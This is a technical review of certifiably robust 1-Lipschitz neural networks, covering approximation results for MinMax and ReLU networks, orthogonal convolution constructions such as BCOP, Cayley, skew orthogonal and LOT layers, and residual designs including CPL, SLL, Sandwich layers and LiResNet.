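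This argument fails if the limit is on spectral norms. Stacking two copies of the row (1, 0) gives a matrix with spectral norm √2, even though each row has length 1. The theorem therefore left open whether MinMax networks with spectral norms of at most 1, the usual kind in l2 certification, can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function.

The restriction to one output also matters, because a classifier needs a logit for every class. If each logit is approximated separately, the vector of m logits may have a Lipschitz constant of up to √m, as *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* (2026) notes for GroupSort networks. The effect on certification is smaller. The difference between two logits can change at a rate of up to 2 instead of √2, so the certified radius for the same margin is about 29% smaller.

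Plain ReLU networks can't represent |x| exactly under these limits, but ReLU does better inside a residual layer, which adds a correction to its input. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) proved in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output. They can do this because such a layer can sort. For a pair (a, b), it computes ReLU(b − a), adds the result to a and subtracts it from b. With (−3, 4), the correction is 7 and the output is (4, −3), the same as MinMax's.

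Murari and colleagues' first theorem requires the network as a whole to be 1-Lipschitz but puts no limit on its first linear map. In practice, designers limit that map's norm to 1, and Murari and colleagues say that their theory does not cover networks built that way. Their second theorem limits every layer explicitly and needs a width only three greater than the number of inputs, but it applies to a new design with extra linear maps between the residual layers. They also extended the first theorem to several outputs, but without guaranteeing that the approximating networks are 1-Lipschitz, which a certificate requires.

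In October 2026, Brau and colleagues still described the case of several outputs as unknown. A month later, *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks* (Goujon, 2026) settled it for plain ReLU networks whose layers all have spectral norms of at most 1. On any closed and bounded set of inputs, these networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function, whatever its number of inputs and outputs. The proof is formally verified in Lean.

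The proof takes a finite set of inputs and moves each one to its target output in J small steps, which together make a quarter turn. Each step multiplies the points' scale by cos(90°/J), so the points end with 50% of their original scale if J is 2, 88% if J is 10, and 99% if J is 100. Stacks of ReLU layers approximate each step by clipping the points in one direction at a time. In the other directions, the network adds a large constant before ReLU and subtracts it afterwards, so that ReLU receives only positive values and leaves them unchanged.

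This is compatible with the earlier negative results, because the theorem of Anil et al. rules out an exact copy of |x| but not a close approximation, and Huster et al. used the l∞ norm. Goujon's result also holds for MinMax, which answers the question left open in 2018. A MinMax layer can reproduce ReLU by pairing each value with a zero and keeping the larger of the two, which raises no spectral norm above 1.

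For several classes, no one has proved that a network of practical size is enough. Goujon's theorem sets no limit on width or depth, and it doesn't show that training can find the right weights. Even for one output, the known networks are discouragingly large. For functions with bounded slope, the MinMax networks that González-Sanz and colleagues construct under l∞ limits have a fixed width and a depth proportional to (1/error)^q, where q is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, halving the error makes the network about a thousand times deeper, though smoother functions need fewer weights.

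### Corners in the decision boundary

MinMax shares another limitation with ReLU. Both are piecewise linear, so the network's output consists of flat pieces joined at creases. According to *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023), this makes certificates too small near corners, even if the Lipschitz bound is exact.

Suppose one class occupies the region where both coordinates are negative and the other occupies the rest of the plane, so the boundary has a right-angled corner at the origin. A MinMax network with two hidden units can represent this boundary by using the larger coordinate as its score, which has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. The point (0.8, 0.8) has a score of 0.8 and therefore a certified radius of 0.8, but the nearest boundary point is the origin, 1.13 away. The points exactly 1 away from the boundary form a curve around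 the corner, whereas the points with a score of 1 form another right angle.

The gap grows with the number of dimensions. If d perpendicular surfaces meet at a corner, a point can be √d times as far from the boundary as its certificate shows. In the cube of side ε opposite the corner, this method certifies no points at radius ε. The share of the cube that lies within ε of the corner falls from 79% in two dimensions to 0.25% in ten, so in ten dimensions almost all of the cube is safe but uncertified.

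More units help because many small flat pieces can approximate a curve. Leino trained networks on two-dimensional data arranged around such a corner. With 20 hidden units, certified accuracy was better than with the minimal two-unit solution, but certifying nearly every point took 200 units. Networks that were too small tended to blunt the corner, which may be one reason certified networks lose clean accuracy. Extra units may not help on new images, because training rounds off only the corners near training images.

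Leino also proved that the limitation comes from the flat pieces, not from the global Lipschitz constant. If the network can compute any Lipschitz function, every decision boundary has a function that certifies exactly the safe points. Leino therefore recommends smooth activations that preserve the gradient's length.

We can't infer from a two-dimensional example how much corners reduce certified accuracy on real images. β-Abs, Householder and N-activations are also piecewise linear. The LipNeXt network of Hu and colleagues has one curved component, a final pooling layer that replaces each channel with the square root of its summed squares, but their ablations do not measure its effect.

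## How is a convolution made orthogonal?

MinMax keeps the gradient's length, but the linear layers can still shorten the gradient. Orthogonal layers don't, because all their singular values are 1. They also tighten the product of layer bounds, which overestimates the network's Lipschitz constant when one layer stretches a direction that the next one shrinks. Orthogonal layers do neither, so for a hundred of them in a row, the product bound and the true norm are both 1.

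Suppose every hidden layer preserves the gradient's length, and the last layer's weight vectors are orthogonal and have length 1. The difference between any two of these vectors then has length √2. At almost every input, the gradient of the difference between two class scores therefore has length exactly √2, the value the basic certificate uses when L is 1.

Dividing a layer's weights by their spectral norm also guarantees a bound of 1, but the other singular values can stay well below 1. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* with a diagonal 2 × 2 matrix whose entries, a and b, are trained to maximise 2a + b while the norm stays at or below 1. The best choice is a = b = 1, but each gradient step raises a twice as fast as b, and dividing both by the larger one after every step leads to a = 1 and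 b = 0.5. In the trained network they examined, this kind of normalisation had pushed many singular values towards zero.

### Why orthogonalising the kernel is not enough

Several standard algorithms turn a matrix into an orthogonal one, but applying them to a convolution's kernel, laid out as a matrix, does not necessarily make the convolution orthogonal. Consider a one-channel kernel with two weights that slides along a row of pixels. As a matrix, this kernel is a single row, which counts as orthogonal if its Euclidean length is 1. The weights (0.71, 0.71) satisfy this, and each output is then 0.71 times the sum of two neighbouring pixels. Every output is 1.41 times the input if all the pixels are equal, and 0 if they alternate between 1 and −1. The convolution's singular values therefore range from 0 to √2, although the kernel's only singular value is 1.

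Dividing the weights by √2 reduces the largest singular value to 1, but the smallest is still 0. For a K × K kernel, the corresponding divisor is K. The resulting layer is 1-Lipschitz but can still shorten the gradient.

No pair of nonzero weights makes a single-channel, two-weight convolution orthogonal. With weights a and b, the convolution scales a row of equal pixels by |a + b| and a row that alternates between x and −x by |a − b|. Orthogonality requires both factors to be 1, which happens only if a or b is zero. The layer then copies or shifts the row, possibly with its sign reversed. With a kernel this small, an orthogonal convolution needs more than one channel to mix neighbouring pixels.

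### BCOP: shifting part of each pixel

Li and colleagues built orthogonal convolutions from simple shifts, in a method called block convolution orthogonal parameterization (BCOP). At each position, the channel values form a vector. A projector P splits this vector into two perpendicular parts. One part stays where it is, and the other moves to the next position:

new value at position i = P × (value at i) + (I − P) × (value at i − 1)

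For example, if there are two channels and P projects onto the direction (1, 1), a pixel with the values (3, 1) splits into (2, 2), which stays, and (1, −1), which moves to the neighbouring pixel. The squared lengths of these parts are 8 and 2, which add up to 10, the squared length of the original. At each pixel, the part that arrives is perpendicular to the part that stayed, so the total squared length over the whole row doesn't change.

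BCOP constructs a K × K kernel in three steps:

1. It orthogonalises a free c × c matrix, where c is the number of channels. The result, H, mixes the channels at each pixel.
2. It orthogonalises 2(K − 1) further free matrices, each with c rows and c/2 columns. If R is one of the results, RRᵀ is a projector.
3. It composes H with the shifts that these projectors define, alternating between vertical and horizontal ones, and multiplies everything out into a single kernel.

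The finished convolution is orthogonal because it is a composition of orthogonal maps. A 3 × 3 kernel requires five orthogonalised matrices. Li and colleagues orthogonalise each one with Björck's algorithm, which repeats the Parseval update with β = ½. They run 20 rounds, the first four of which raise a singular value of 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. Unlike Parseval networks, BCOP runs this calculation inside the network at every training step, so ordinary gradient steps on the free matrices cannot undo the constraint.

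The projectors have a fixed rank of c/2 because gradient descent changes weights gradually, but a rank can only change in whole numbers. The set of orthogonal convolutions is therefore split into disconnected pieces, and training can't leave the piece it starts in. For one-dimensional kernels of width 3 with 64 channels, there are 258 pieces. Li and his co-authors proved that projectors of half rank on twice as many channels can reproduce every convolution of this kind, though this takes four times as many parameters. The construction still can't represent some two-dimensional orthogonal convolutions.

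The convolutional layers still learn a good deal under these restrictions. Freezing them at their initial values and training only the fully connected layers reduced certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58.3% to 27.5%.

The computation needed to build the kernel grows with c³ but does not depend on the image size. On a network with four convolutional layers, one training step took 0.138 seconds, compared with 0.041 seconds for ordinary convolutions.

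### One small matrix per frequency

Other constructions use the Fourier transform, which turns a convolution into one small matrix per frequency, as in the spectral norm calculation of Szegedy and colleagues. With c channels, each matrix is c × c and multiplies a vector of c complex numbers, one per channel. For a 32 × 32 image with 64 channels, the full convolution is a matrix with 65,536 rows. The Fourier transform replaces it with 1,024 matrices of size 64 × 64.

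The Fourier transform, suitably scaled, preserves length, so the convolution is orthogonal exactly when each of the small matrices preserves length. Any formula that produces orthogonal matrices can therefore be applied to each frequency separately. Because the matrices are complex, the conjugate transpose replaces the ordinary transpose.

The split works because a convolution preserves a wave pattern's frequency, but this is true only if the image has no edges. The calculation therefore assumes circular padding, in which a kernel that reaches past the right edge continues at the left. Most image classifiers instead use zero padding, which treats everything outside the image as zero.

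Li and colleagues showed that zero padding restricts an orthogonal convolution more than circular padding does. For a row of pixels, a kernel can consist of three matrices, one each for the left neighbour, the pixel itself and the right neighbour. In an orthogonal layer, every output must have the same total weight. With zero padding, the leftmost pixel has no left neighbour, so its output can have the same total as one in the middle only if the left matrix is zero. The right matrix must be zero for the same reason at the other end. This leaves a 1 × 1 convolution, which doesn't mix neighbouring pixels. BCOP therefore also uses circular padding.

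### The Cayley transform

Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, start from a free matrix B and compute A = B − Bᵀ. This matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning that transposing it reverses its sign. The Cayley transform then gives

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The inverse always exists. For a skew-symmetric A, the vector Ax is perpendicular to x, so (I + A)x is at least as long as x and cannot be zero unless x is. To see that Q is orthogonal, replace Aᵀ with −A in the transpose of Q:

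QᵀQ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

The two middle factors can swap places, and everything cancels to I.

Take the skew-symmetric matrix A with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0):

- I − A has rows (1, −1) and (1, 1).
- I + A has rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Its inverse is half the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1).
- The product Q has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0).

Q sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0), so it rotates vectors by a quarter turn. If the entries of A are a and −a instead of 1 and −1, the angle is twice the arctangent of a, which approaches a half turn as a grows but never reaches it. More generally, the Cayley transform cannot produce an orthogonal matrix that sends some nonzero vector to its negative. Trockman and Kolter tried multiplying by random signs to reach some of the missing matrices, without improvement.

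For a convolution, the layer takes the Fourier transform of the kernel and the image, applies the formula to the kernel's small matrix at each frequency, multiplies the image's transform by the result, and transforms back. The resulting filter can extend over the whole image even if the free kernel is only 3 × 3. In 32-bit arithmetic, the ratio of output length to input length stayed between 0.99999 and 1.00001.

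The most computationally intensive step in a Cayley layer is inverting one c × c matrix for each of the n² frequencies of an n × n image, so the computation grows as n²c³. Cayley layers can be faster or slower than BCOP, depending on the network. On a small convolutional network, an epoch took 9 seconds with Cayley layers and 21 with BCOP. On a wide residual network whose layers process larger images, an epoch took 211 seconds with Cayley layers, 109 with BCOP, and 48 with ordinary convolutions.

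Trockman and Kolter's results also cast some doubt on how much exact orthogonality matters. On the small network, Cayley layers certified 59.2% of CIFAR-10 test images at the usual radius, compared with 57.5% for kernels orthogonalised as plain matrices and scaled down. Trockman and Kolter suggested that controlling the Lipschitz constant might matter more than orthogonality, and that orthogonal convolutions might show their real advantage only in deeper networks.

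### Skew orthogonal convolutions

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions*, also start from a skew-symmetric matrix, but they take its exponential:

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

The transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), which is also its inverse, so exp(A) is orthogonal. For the 2 × 2 matrix above, the exponential is a rotation by one radian, or about 57 degrees, in the opposite direction to the Cayley result.

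This method needs no Fourier transform. The layer makes a skew-symmetric convolution by flipping an unconstrained kernel horizontally and vertically, swapping its input and output channels, and subtracting the result from the original kernel. It then convolves the image with the resulting kernel repeatedly, divides the successive results by 1, 2, 6, 24 and so on, and adds them all to the image.

A computer can sum only a finite number of the series' terms. Singla and Feizi proved that with k terms the error is at most ‖A‖ᵏ/k!, where ‖A‖ is the spectral norm of the skew-symmetric convolution. They scale the kernel to keep this norm below 2.1, because a larger norm could require many more terms. In their trained networks the norm stayed below 1.8. At 1.8, the error bound is 0.047 with the six terms used in training and 0.0000024 with the twelve used for certification.

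With skew orthogonal convolutions, a network with ten convolutional layers took 48 seconds per epoch to train, compared with 122 for BCOP. Training is still much slower than with ordinary convolutions. A ResNet-18 took 111 seconds per epoch with skew orthogonal convolutions and 13 with ordinary ones.

Sources disagree about which padding the proofs assume. In *Orthogonium*, a paper on the software library of that name, Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025) write that the proofs assume circular padding while the code uses zero padding, and that the effect of this mismatch is hard to determine. But Singla and Feizi state that they assume zero padding, and the shift matrices in their proof drop whatever leaves the image. With zero padding, the flipped kernel still gives the transposed matrix, so the exponential is orthogonal. This doesn't contradict the result of Li and colleagues, because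 the layer pads the image again before each of its small convolutions and so isn't a single convolution with zero padding.

### LOT

With skew orthogonal convolutions, small free weights give a layer close to the identity, so penalties that shrink weights also bias what the layer computes. Xu, Li and Li (2022), in *LOT*, short for layer-wise orthogonal training, avoid this by using a map that ignores the scale of the free matrix V:

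W = (VVᵀ)^(−1/2) V

LOT computes W = (VVᵀ)^(-1/2)V, which is orthogonal because WWᵀ = (VVᵀ)^(-1/2)VVᵀ(VVᵀ)^(-1/2) = I. This map sets every singular value of V to 1 and keeps its singular vectors, so diag(3, 0.5) becomes the identity. It leaves V unchanged if V is already orthogonal, so LOT can represent every orthogonal matrix, including reflections, which exponentials of skew-symmetric matrices cannot produce.

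LOT applies the formula at each frequency and computes the inverse square root by Newton's iteration, which needs only multiplications and additions. For 0.25, whose inverse square root is 2, the iteration starts at 1 and gives 1.38, 1.74, 1.95 and 2.00. The iteration requires VVᵀ to start close enough to I, which rescaling V can ensure without changing W.

Xu and colleagues imitate zero padding by surrounding the image with zeros before the Fourier transform, so that the kernel wraps around onto zeros, and cutting off the border afterwards. They found that this improved robustness. Cutting off the border cannot increase the output's norm, so the layer remains 1-Lipschitz, but it no longer preserves the norm exactly.

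LOT takes extra time and memory to train because it runs Newton's iteration at every step. Training is also less smooth because a small change in V can make W jump. For example, changing V from diag(3, 0.01) to diag(3, −0.01) changes W from diag(1, 1) to diag(1, −1). To help deep networks converge, Xu and colleagues start most layers at the identity and average each layer's output with its input.

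### Cholesky orthogonalisation

Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, use a faster calculation for fully connected layers. The Cholesky decomposition writes WWᵀ as LLᵀ, where L has only zeros above its diagonal. (L here is a matrix, not the Lipschitz bound.) The orthogonal weights are L⁻¹W, since

L⁻¹WWᵀ(L⁻¹)ᵀ = L⁻¹LLᵀ(L⁻¹)ᵀ = I.

For example, let W have the rows (3, 4) and (0, 5). Then WWᵀ has the rows (25, 20) and (20, 25), and L has the rows (5, 0) and (4, 3). The first new row is (3, 4)/5, or (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting 4 times the first new row from (0, 5) and dividing the result by 3 gives the second new row, (−0.8, 0.6). The new rows have length 1 and are at right angles.

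Because L is triangular, the computer can find the rows one at a time without computing a general matrix inverse. The work still grows with c³, but standard numerical software does it very efficiently. The Orthogonium version adds a tiny multiple of I to WWᵀ so that the decomposition always exists. This makes the singular values very slightly smaller than 1, so the certificate remains valid.

Hu, Leino and their co-authors penalised the Lipschitz bound of their network's convolutions, as in GloRo Nets, instead of orthogonalising them. They also added eight fully connected Cholesky layers with 2,048 units each. Brau and colleagues list no convolutional form of the Cholesky method.

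### Block reflectors

Lai and colleagues, whose logit annealing loss appeared earlier, introduced block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layers in the same paper. From a free matrix V with fewer columns than rows, the layer computes

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

The matrix V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects a vector onto the space spanned by V's columns, so W reverses the part of the vector in that space and leaves the perpendicular part alone. This is a reflection, which preserves length. If V is the single column (1, 1), W sends (a, b) to (−b, −a). V must have fewer columns than rows because a square, invertible V would always give W = −I, which training could not change.

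The formula needs no series or iteration. It inverts a matrix with only as many rows as V has columns. If V has half as many columns as rows, this takes about an eighth of the work of inverting a full c × c matrix. For convolutions, the layer applies the formula at each frequency, so it also assumes circular padding.

Single reflectors make up only a small part of the orthogonal matrices. Applying a reflector twice returns the original vector, so it can't be a quarter turn, although two reflections in lines 45 degrees apart produce one. Every reflector reverses some vectors, which no matrix from the Cayley transform does, so the two methods have no matrix in common. Yet researchers have trained competitive certified networks with each method, which suggests that a layer doesn't need to be able to represent every orthogonal matrix.

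### Changing the resolution and the number of channels

A layer with different numbers of inputs and outputs cannot be fully orthogonal, but all its singular values can still be 1. Such a layer preserves the length of every input if it has more outputs than inputs. If it has fewer, it loses some information about the input but preserves the length of every backpropagated gradient. An image classifier mostly shrinks its data, from thousands of pixel values to a few class scores. Li and colleagues note that usually only the first layer has more outputs than inputs, so the gradient keeps its length through most of the network.

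Most of the constructions extend to these cases directly. Skew orthogonal convolutions need square matrices, so Singla and Feizi add zero-filled channels to the input or discard some output channels. Trockman and Kolter rearrange the Cayley formula so that it inverts only a matrix of the smaller size.

Classifiers also reduce the resolution, often with a stride of 2, where the kernel moves two pixels at a time. The proofs for these layers assume a stride of 1. The usual solution is to rearrange each 2 × 2 block of pixels into four channels, which changes no values and therefore no lengths, and then apply an orthogonal convolution with stride 1. A 32 × 32 image with 32 channels becomes a 16 × 16 image with 128 channels. If the computation needed to build a kernel grows with the cube of the number of channels, this fourfold increase can require 64 times as much computation.

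*An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025) avoids the rearrangement. Orthogonalising a kernel as a plain matrix fails because neighbouring positions overlap. If the stride equals the kernel's width, they don't overlap, and the plain matrix describes the layer completely. Adaptive orthogonal convolution (AOC) therefore composes a BCOP convolution of stride 1 with such a strided kernel into a single kernel. For example, a 3 × 3 BCOP kernel followed by a 2 × 2 kernel with stride 2 gives one 4 × 4 kernel with stride 2.

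The same approach works for other common variants, such as grouped convolutions, which process separate sets of channels independently, and transposed convolutions, which raise the resolution. The team reports that training on ImageNet with 256 images per batch takes at most 1.13 times as long as with ordinary convolutions. Large batches help because the layer builds its kernel once per training step, whatever the batch size.

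### What remains to compute after training

Once training ends, the free parameters stop changing, so the network can store the results of the expensive steps. The remaining work differs between the constructions:

| Construction | Stored after training | Work for each image |
|---|---|---|
| BCOP and AOC | One ordinary kernel | One convolution |
| Cayley, LOT and block reflectors | One matrix per frequency | Fourier transform, one multiplication per frequency, inverse transform |
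| Skew orthogonal, original version | The skew-symmetric kernel | Eleven convolutions |
| Skew orthogonal, Orthogonium version | One larger kernel | One convolution |
| Cholesky, fully connected layers only | One matrix | One matrix multiplication |

Storing a matrix for every frequency takes a lot of memory. For a 32 × 32 image with 64 channels, symmetry leaves 544 distinct matrices, which hold about 2.2 million complex numbers, compared with 36,864 weights in an ordinary 3 × 3 kernel. The number of matrices also grows with the image, so these layers are hard to use on 224 × 224 photographs. For LOT, Xu and colleagues compute the matrices in 64-bit arithmetic, because Newton's iteration was sometimes unstable in 32 bits, and convert them back to 32 bits for storage. With the matrices stored, their networks took about a third of the baselines' evaluation time.

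Orthogonium stores a skew orthogonal layer's kernel by multiplying the series out into one kernel after each weight update. Brau and colleagues write that the kernel cannot be stored, which is true of the original version. The combined kernel is larger, since three successive 3 × 3 convolutions cover 7 × 7 pixels, and large kernels run less efficiently. Boissin and colleagues therefore found only a limited gain in speed, but the memory savings allowed larger networks and batches. The stored version needs circular padding to be exactly orthogonal. With zero padding, one large convolution treats the image's edges differently from several small ones, and the result of Li and colleagues applies again.

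The Orthogonium tests check for such mismatches by constructing a layer's full matrix for an 8 × 8 image and computing every singular value. Padding errors show up clearly on an image that small because the kernel extends past the edge at a large share of positions.

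## How do deeper and residual networks keep a tight bound?

Orthogonal layers keep the bound tight in a plain chain of layers. Most deep image classifiers also have skip connections, where a block with input x and branch g returns x + g(x). Skip connections keep gradients from vanishing in deep networks, but they loosen the Lipschitz bound. By the addition rule, the block's bound is 1 plus the bound of g. If g is 1-Lipschitz, the block's bound is 2, and sixteen such blocks in a row have a bound of 2^16, or 65,536. An image with a margin of 2 would then get a certified radius of about 0.00002.

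If g(x) = x, the bound is exact because every block doubles its input. But if g(x) = −ReLU(x), the block leaves negative values unchanged and turns positive ones into zero. One such block has a true Lipschitz constant of 1, and so does a stack of sixteen. The addition rule gives both networks the same bound because it accounts for how fast g changes but not in which direction.

Luo and colleagues prove a general version of the bound for networks whose connections form no loops. It multiplies the bounds along each path from input to output and adds the products. Sixteen residual blocks contain 65,536 paths, since a path can go through each block's branch or around it.

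Parseval networks and LOT average x and g(x) instead of adding them. This keeps the bound at 1, but the true slope can be far lower. If g rotates every vector by 90 degrees, the average is about 71% as long as x, and sixteen such blocks shrink every change in the input to 1/256 of its size. Researchers therefore looked for deep designs with a bound of 1 and a true slope close to it.

### Almost-orthogonal layers

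Prach and Lampert did without skip connections and designed layers that work in long plain chains. Their almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) rescale the columns of a free matrix P. Let M = PᵀP, whose entries are the inner products of P's columns. The layer divides column i by √s_i, where s_i is the sum of the absolute values in row i of M. The resulting matrix W never lengthens a vector:

1. Take any vector v and let w_i = v_i/√s_i. Then Wv = Pw, and its squared length is the sum of M_ij w_i w_j over all i and j.
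2. Each term is at most ½|M_ij|(w_i² + w_j²), because 2ab is never more than a² + b².
3. M is symmetric, so these limits add up to the sum of s_i w_i² over all i. This equals the sum of v_i², the squared length of v.

For example, let P have the columns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Then M has the rows (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1), and both row sums are 1.6. Dividing P by √1.6 gives a matrix with the columns (0.79, 0) and (0.47, 0.63). Its singular values are 1 and 0.5, so its norm is exactly 1, but it shrinks vectors in one direction by half.

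If the columns of P are at right angles, the layer does not shrink its inputs. For P = diag(3, 0.5), the row sums of PᵀP are 9 and 0.25, and the layer rescales P to the identity. Dividing P by its spectral norm would instead give diag(1, 0.17). Shrinking reduces the range of the network's outputs, so training favours columns at right angles. In a trained layer, Prach and Lampert found that most columns of W had a length close to 1 and most pairs were nearly perpendicular.

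For a convolution, the row sums come from convolving the kernel with itself, so the computation doesn't depend on the image size. The two-weight kernel (0.71, 0.71) from the previous section gives 0.5, 1 and 0.5, which add up to 2. The layer therefore divides the weights by √2, which is no more than is needed. The method allows zero padding, and after training the layer is an ordinary convolution. Prach and Lampert initialized most layers to the identity and trained chains of 14 convolutional and 14 fully connected layers.

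### Convex potential layers

Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, kept the skip connection but chose a branch that can't push two inputs apart. Their convex potential layer (CPL) computes

x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b).

The layer is one step of gradient descent on a convex (bowl-shaped) function of x. Such a step doesn't move two points farther apart if the step size is small enough. For the function kx²/2, a step of size h takes x to (1 − hk)x, which is no farther from zero than x as long as h is at most 2/k. In the layer, ‖W‖² corresponds to k.

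A direct proof takes three steps:

1. Compare two inputs that differ by d. Before the ReLU, their values differ by Wd. The slope of ReLU is between 0 and 1, so ReLU multiplies each entry of this difference by a number in that range. Let S be the diagonal matrix of these numbers.
2. The two outputs then differ by (I − (2/‖W‖²) WᵀSW) d.
3. The matrix WᵀSW is symmetric, with eigenvalues between 0 and ‖W‖². The eigenvalues of the matrix in step 2 therefore lie between −1 and 1, so it lengthens no vector.

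ReLU does much less harm in a CPL than in a plain network. If the rows of W have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, a unit that is off leaves the gradient unchanged and a unit that is on reflects it, so the gradient keeps its length either way. The pair-sorting residual layer described earlier is a CPL whose W is the single row (−1, 1).

When the rows of W are not orthogonal, the layer can lose information. For example, if all units are on and W has singular values 1 and 0.71, the layer multiplies the input's component along the second singular direction by 1 − 2 × 0.71² ≈ 0, which removes it.

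Meunier and colleagues suggest that such losses explain why their network's lead over a competitor was larger under attack than in certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, their smallest network certified 32.2% of images at a radius of 108/255, compared with 29.5% for a network of skew orthogonal convolutions. Under a ten-step attack at the larger radius of 0.8, it led by more than 10 points. If the true slope is well below 1, the network is more robust than its certificates show.

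The layer needs ‖W‖, which the team estimated with one round of power iteration per training step and 100 rounds before certification. The skip connections let the team train networks up to 1,000 layers deep, with no normalisation layers.

### One condition for several layers

CPL divides the contribution of every unit by the same number, ‖W‖², so a single direction that W stretches strongly weakens all the units. Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, gave each unit its own divisor. Their layer is

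x − 2WT⁻¹ ReLU(Wᵀx + b),

where T is a diagonal matrix and each column of W now belongs to one unit. The layer is 1-Lipschitz if T − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalues. The proof for CPL still works, because this condition keeps the eigenvalues of WT⁻¹SWᵀ between 0 and 1.

The same condition makes the linear layer WT^(−1/2)x + b 1-Lipschitz, so every choice of T gives two layers:

| Diagonal of T | Linear layer | Residual layer |
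|---|---|---|
| ‖W‖² in every place | W divided by its spectral norm | CPL |
| 1 in every place, if WᵀW = I | Orthogonal layer | Reflections, one for each active unit |
| Absolute row sums of WᵀW | AOL | Residual form of AOL |
| Weighted absolute row sums of WᵀW | AOL with learned weights | SLL |

The last row gives the SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL). SDP stands for semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation in which certain matrices must have no negative eigenvalues. SLL learns a positive number q_i for each unit and sets entry i of T to the sum of |M_ij| q_j/q_i over all j, where M = WᵀW. The only change needed in the AOL proof is that the limit in step 2 becomes ½|M_ij|(r w_i² + w_j²/r), where r = q_j/q_i. This limit holds for any positive r.

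The learned numbers q let training shift influence from one unit to another. For the matrix M with rows (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1), AOL's divisors are both 1.6. With q = (1, 2), they become 2.2 and 1.3, so the first unit has less effect and the second has more.

The residual layers can't use MinMax inside the branch because the proof requires an activation that multiplies each entry of a change in its input by a number between 0 and 1. In MinMax, a change in one value can move to the other position in the pair. Araujo and colleagues used ReLU instead. In an October 2023 erratum, they said that a mistake in their code had made the accuracies in the original paper incorrect.

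### Sandwich layers

The condition on T is a special case of a more general one. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) uses semidefinite programming to bound the Lipschitz constant of a trained network. The method searches for the smallest bound implied by the limits on each activation's slope. This bound can be much tighter than the product of layer norms, but the search is too slow for training large networks.

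Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, avoided the search. They found formulas that turn free parameters into a network meeting the 2019 condition, and that can produce every such network. The formulas lead to a new type of layer, called a Sandwich layer because the activation sits between two matrices:

√2 Aᵀ ReLU(√2 Bx + b), where AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I.

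A version of the Cayley transform produces A and B together. The full layer also learns a positive number for each unit, dividing by it before the activation and multiplying by it afterwards. These numbers cancel in the proof that the layer is 1-Lipschitz:

1. Let d be the difference between two inputs and y the resulting difference just after the activation. Because the activation's slope is between 0 and 1, ‖y‖² is at most the inner product of y and √2 Bd. This is at most t‖d‖, where t = √2 ‖Bᵀy‖.
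2. The outputs differ by √2 Aᵀy. Since AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I, the squared length of this difference is 2‖y‖² − t².
3. By step 1, that is at most 2t‖d‖ − t². This never exceeds ‖d‖², because ‖d‖² − 2t‖d‖ + t² is the square of ‖d‖ − t.

If A = diag(0.8, 0.6) and B = diag(0.6, 0.8), the linear maps before and after the activation each have norm 1.13, so the product bound is 1.28. But the layer multiplies each coordinate by at most 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, so it is 1-Lipschitz. Limiting each linear map to norm 1 would exclude this layer.

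Brau and colleagues print the formula without the factors of √2. That version is also 1-Lipschitz, but its slope can never exceed one half.

Wang and Manchester report that on CIFAR-100 a Sandwich network with 3 million parameters was about as accurate as an SLL network with 118 million. Their comparison appeared before the SLL erratum, so the size of the reduction in parameters is uncertain.

*LipKernel* (2024) lists practical drawbacks of convolutional Sandwich layers. These layers need circular padding, and after training they run either in the Fourier domain or with a kernel as large as the image. Their published code also accepts only images whose side length is a power of two. LipKernel builds on the same kind of condition but computes an ordinary small kernel, and it allows zero padding and pooling. Both methods invert matrices during training.

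### LiResNet: a linear branch

Hu, Zou and colleagues, whose EMMA loss appeared earlier, solved the problem of skip connections in 2023 by removing the activation from the branch. Their network is called LiResNet, short for linear residual network. If the branch is a linear map W, the block computes

x + Wx = (I + W)x,

which is a single linear map. Power iteration can estimate the norm of I + W directly, so the addition rule is unnecessary. The activation follows after the block.

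The addition rule can give a residual block a bound well above its true norm. Suppose the block computes x + Wx, where W rotates every vector by 120 degrees. W has norm 1, so the rule gives a bound of 2. But x + Wx is exactly as long as x, so the block's true norm is 1. Over sixteen such blocks, using the true norm lowers the bound from 65,536 to 1.

Making the branch linear makes each block somewhat less expressive. For a convolution, adding x only adds 1 to the central weight of the kernel that maps each channel to itself, so the block can't compute anything that an ordinary convolution of the same size couldn't. The skip connection still helps training. When the weights in W are small, the block is close to the identity, whereas a plain convolution with small weights would shrink its input almost to zero.

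Like a GloRo Net, LiResNet multiplies the estimated norms of its blocks and penalises the product through the loss instead of making the network 1-Lipschitz by construction, so the bound can still be loose.

In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues put the eight Cholesky layers described earlier after LiResNet's convolutions. Because these layers are orthogonal, they make the network larger without loosening the bound. They have about 34 million weights, which roughly matches the ImageNet network's growth from 51 to 83 million parameters, as reported in Hu and colleagues' 2026 LipNeXt paper. Hu, Leino and colleagues also added generated images to the training data.

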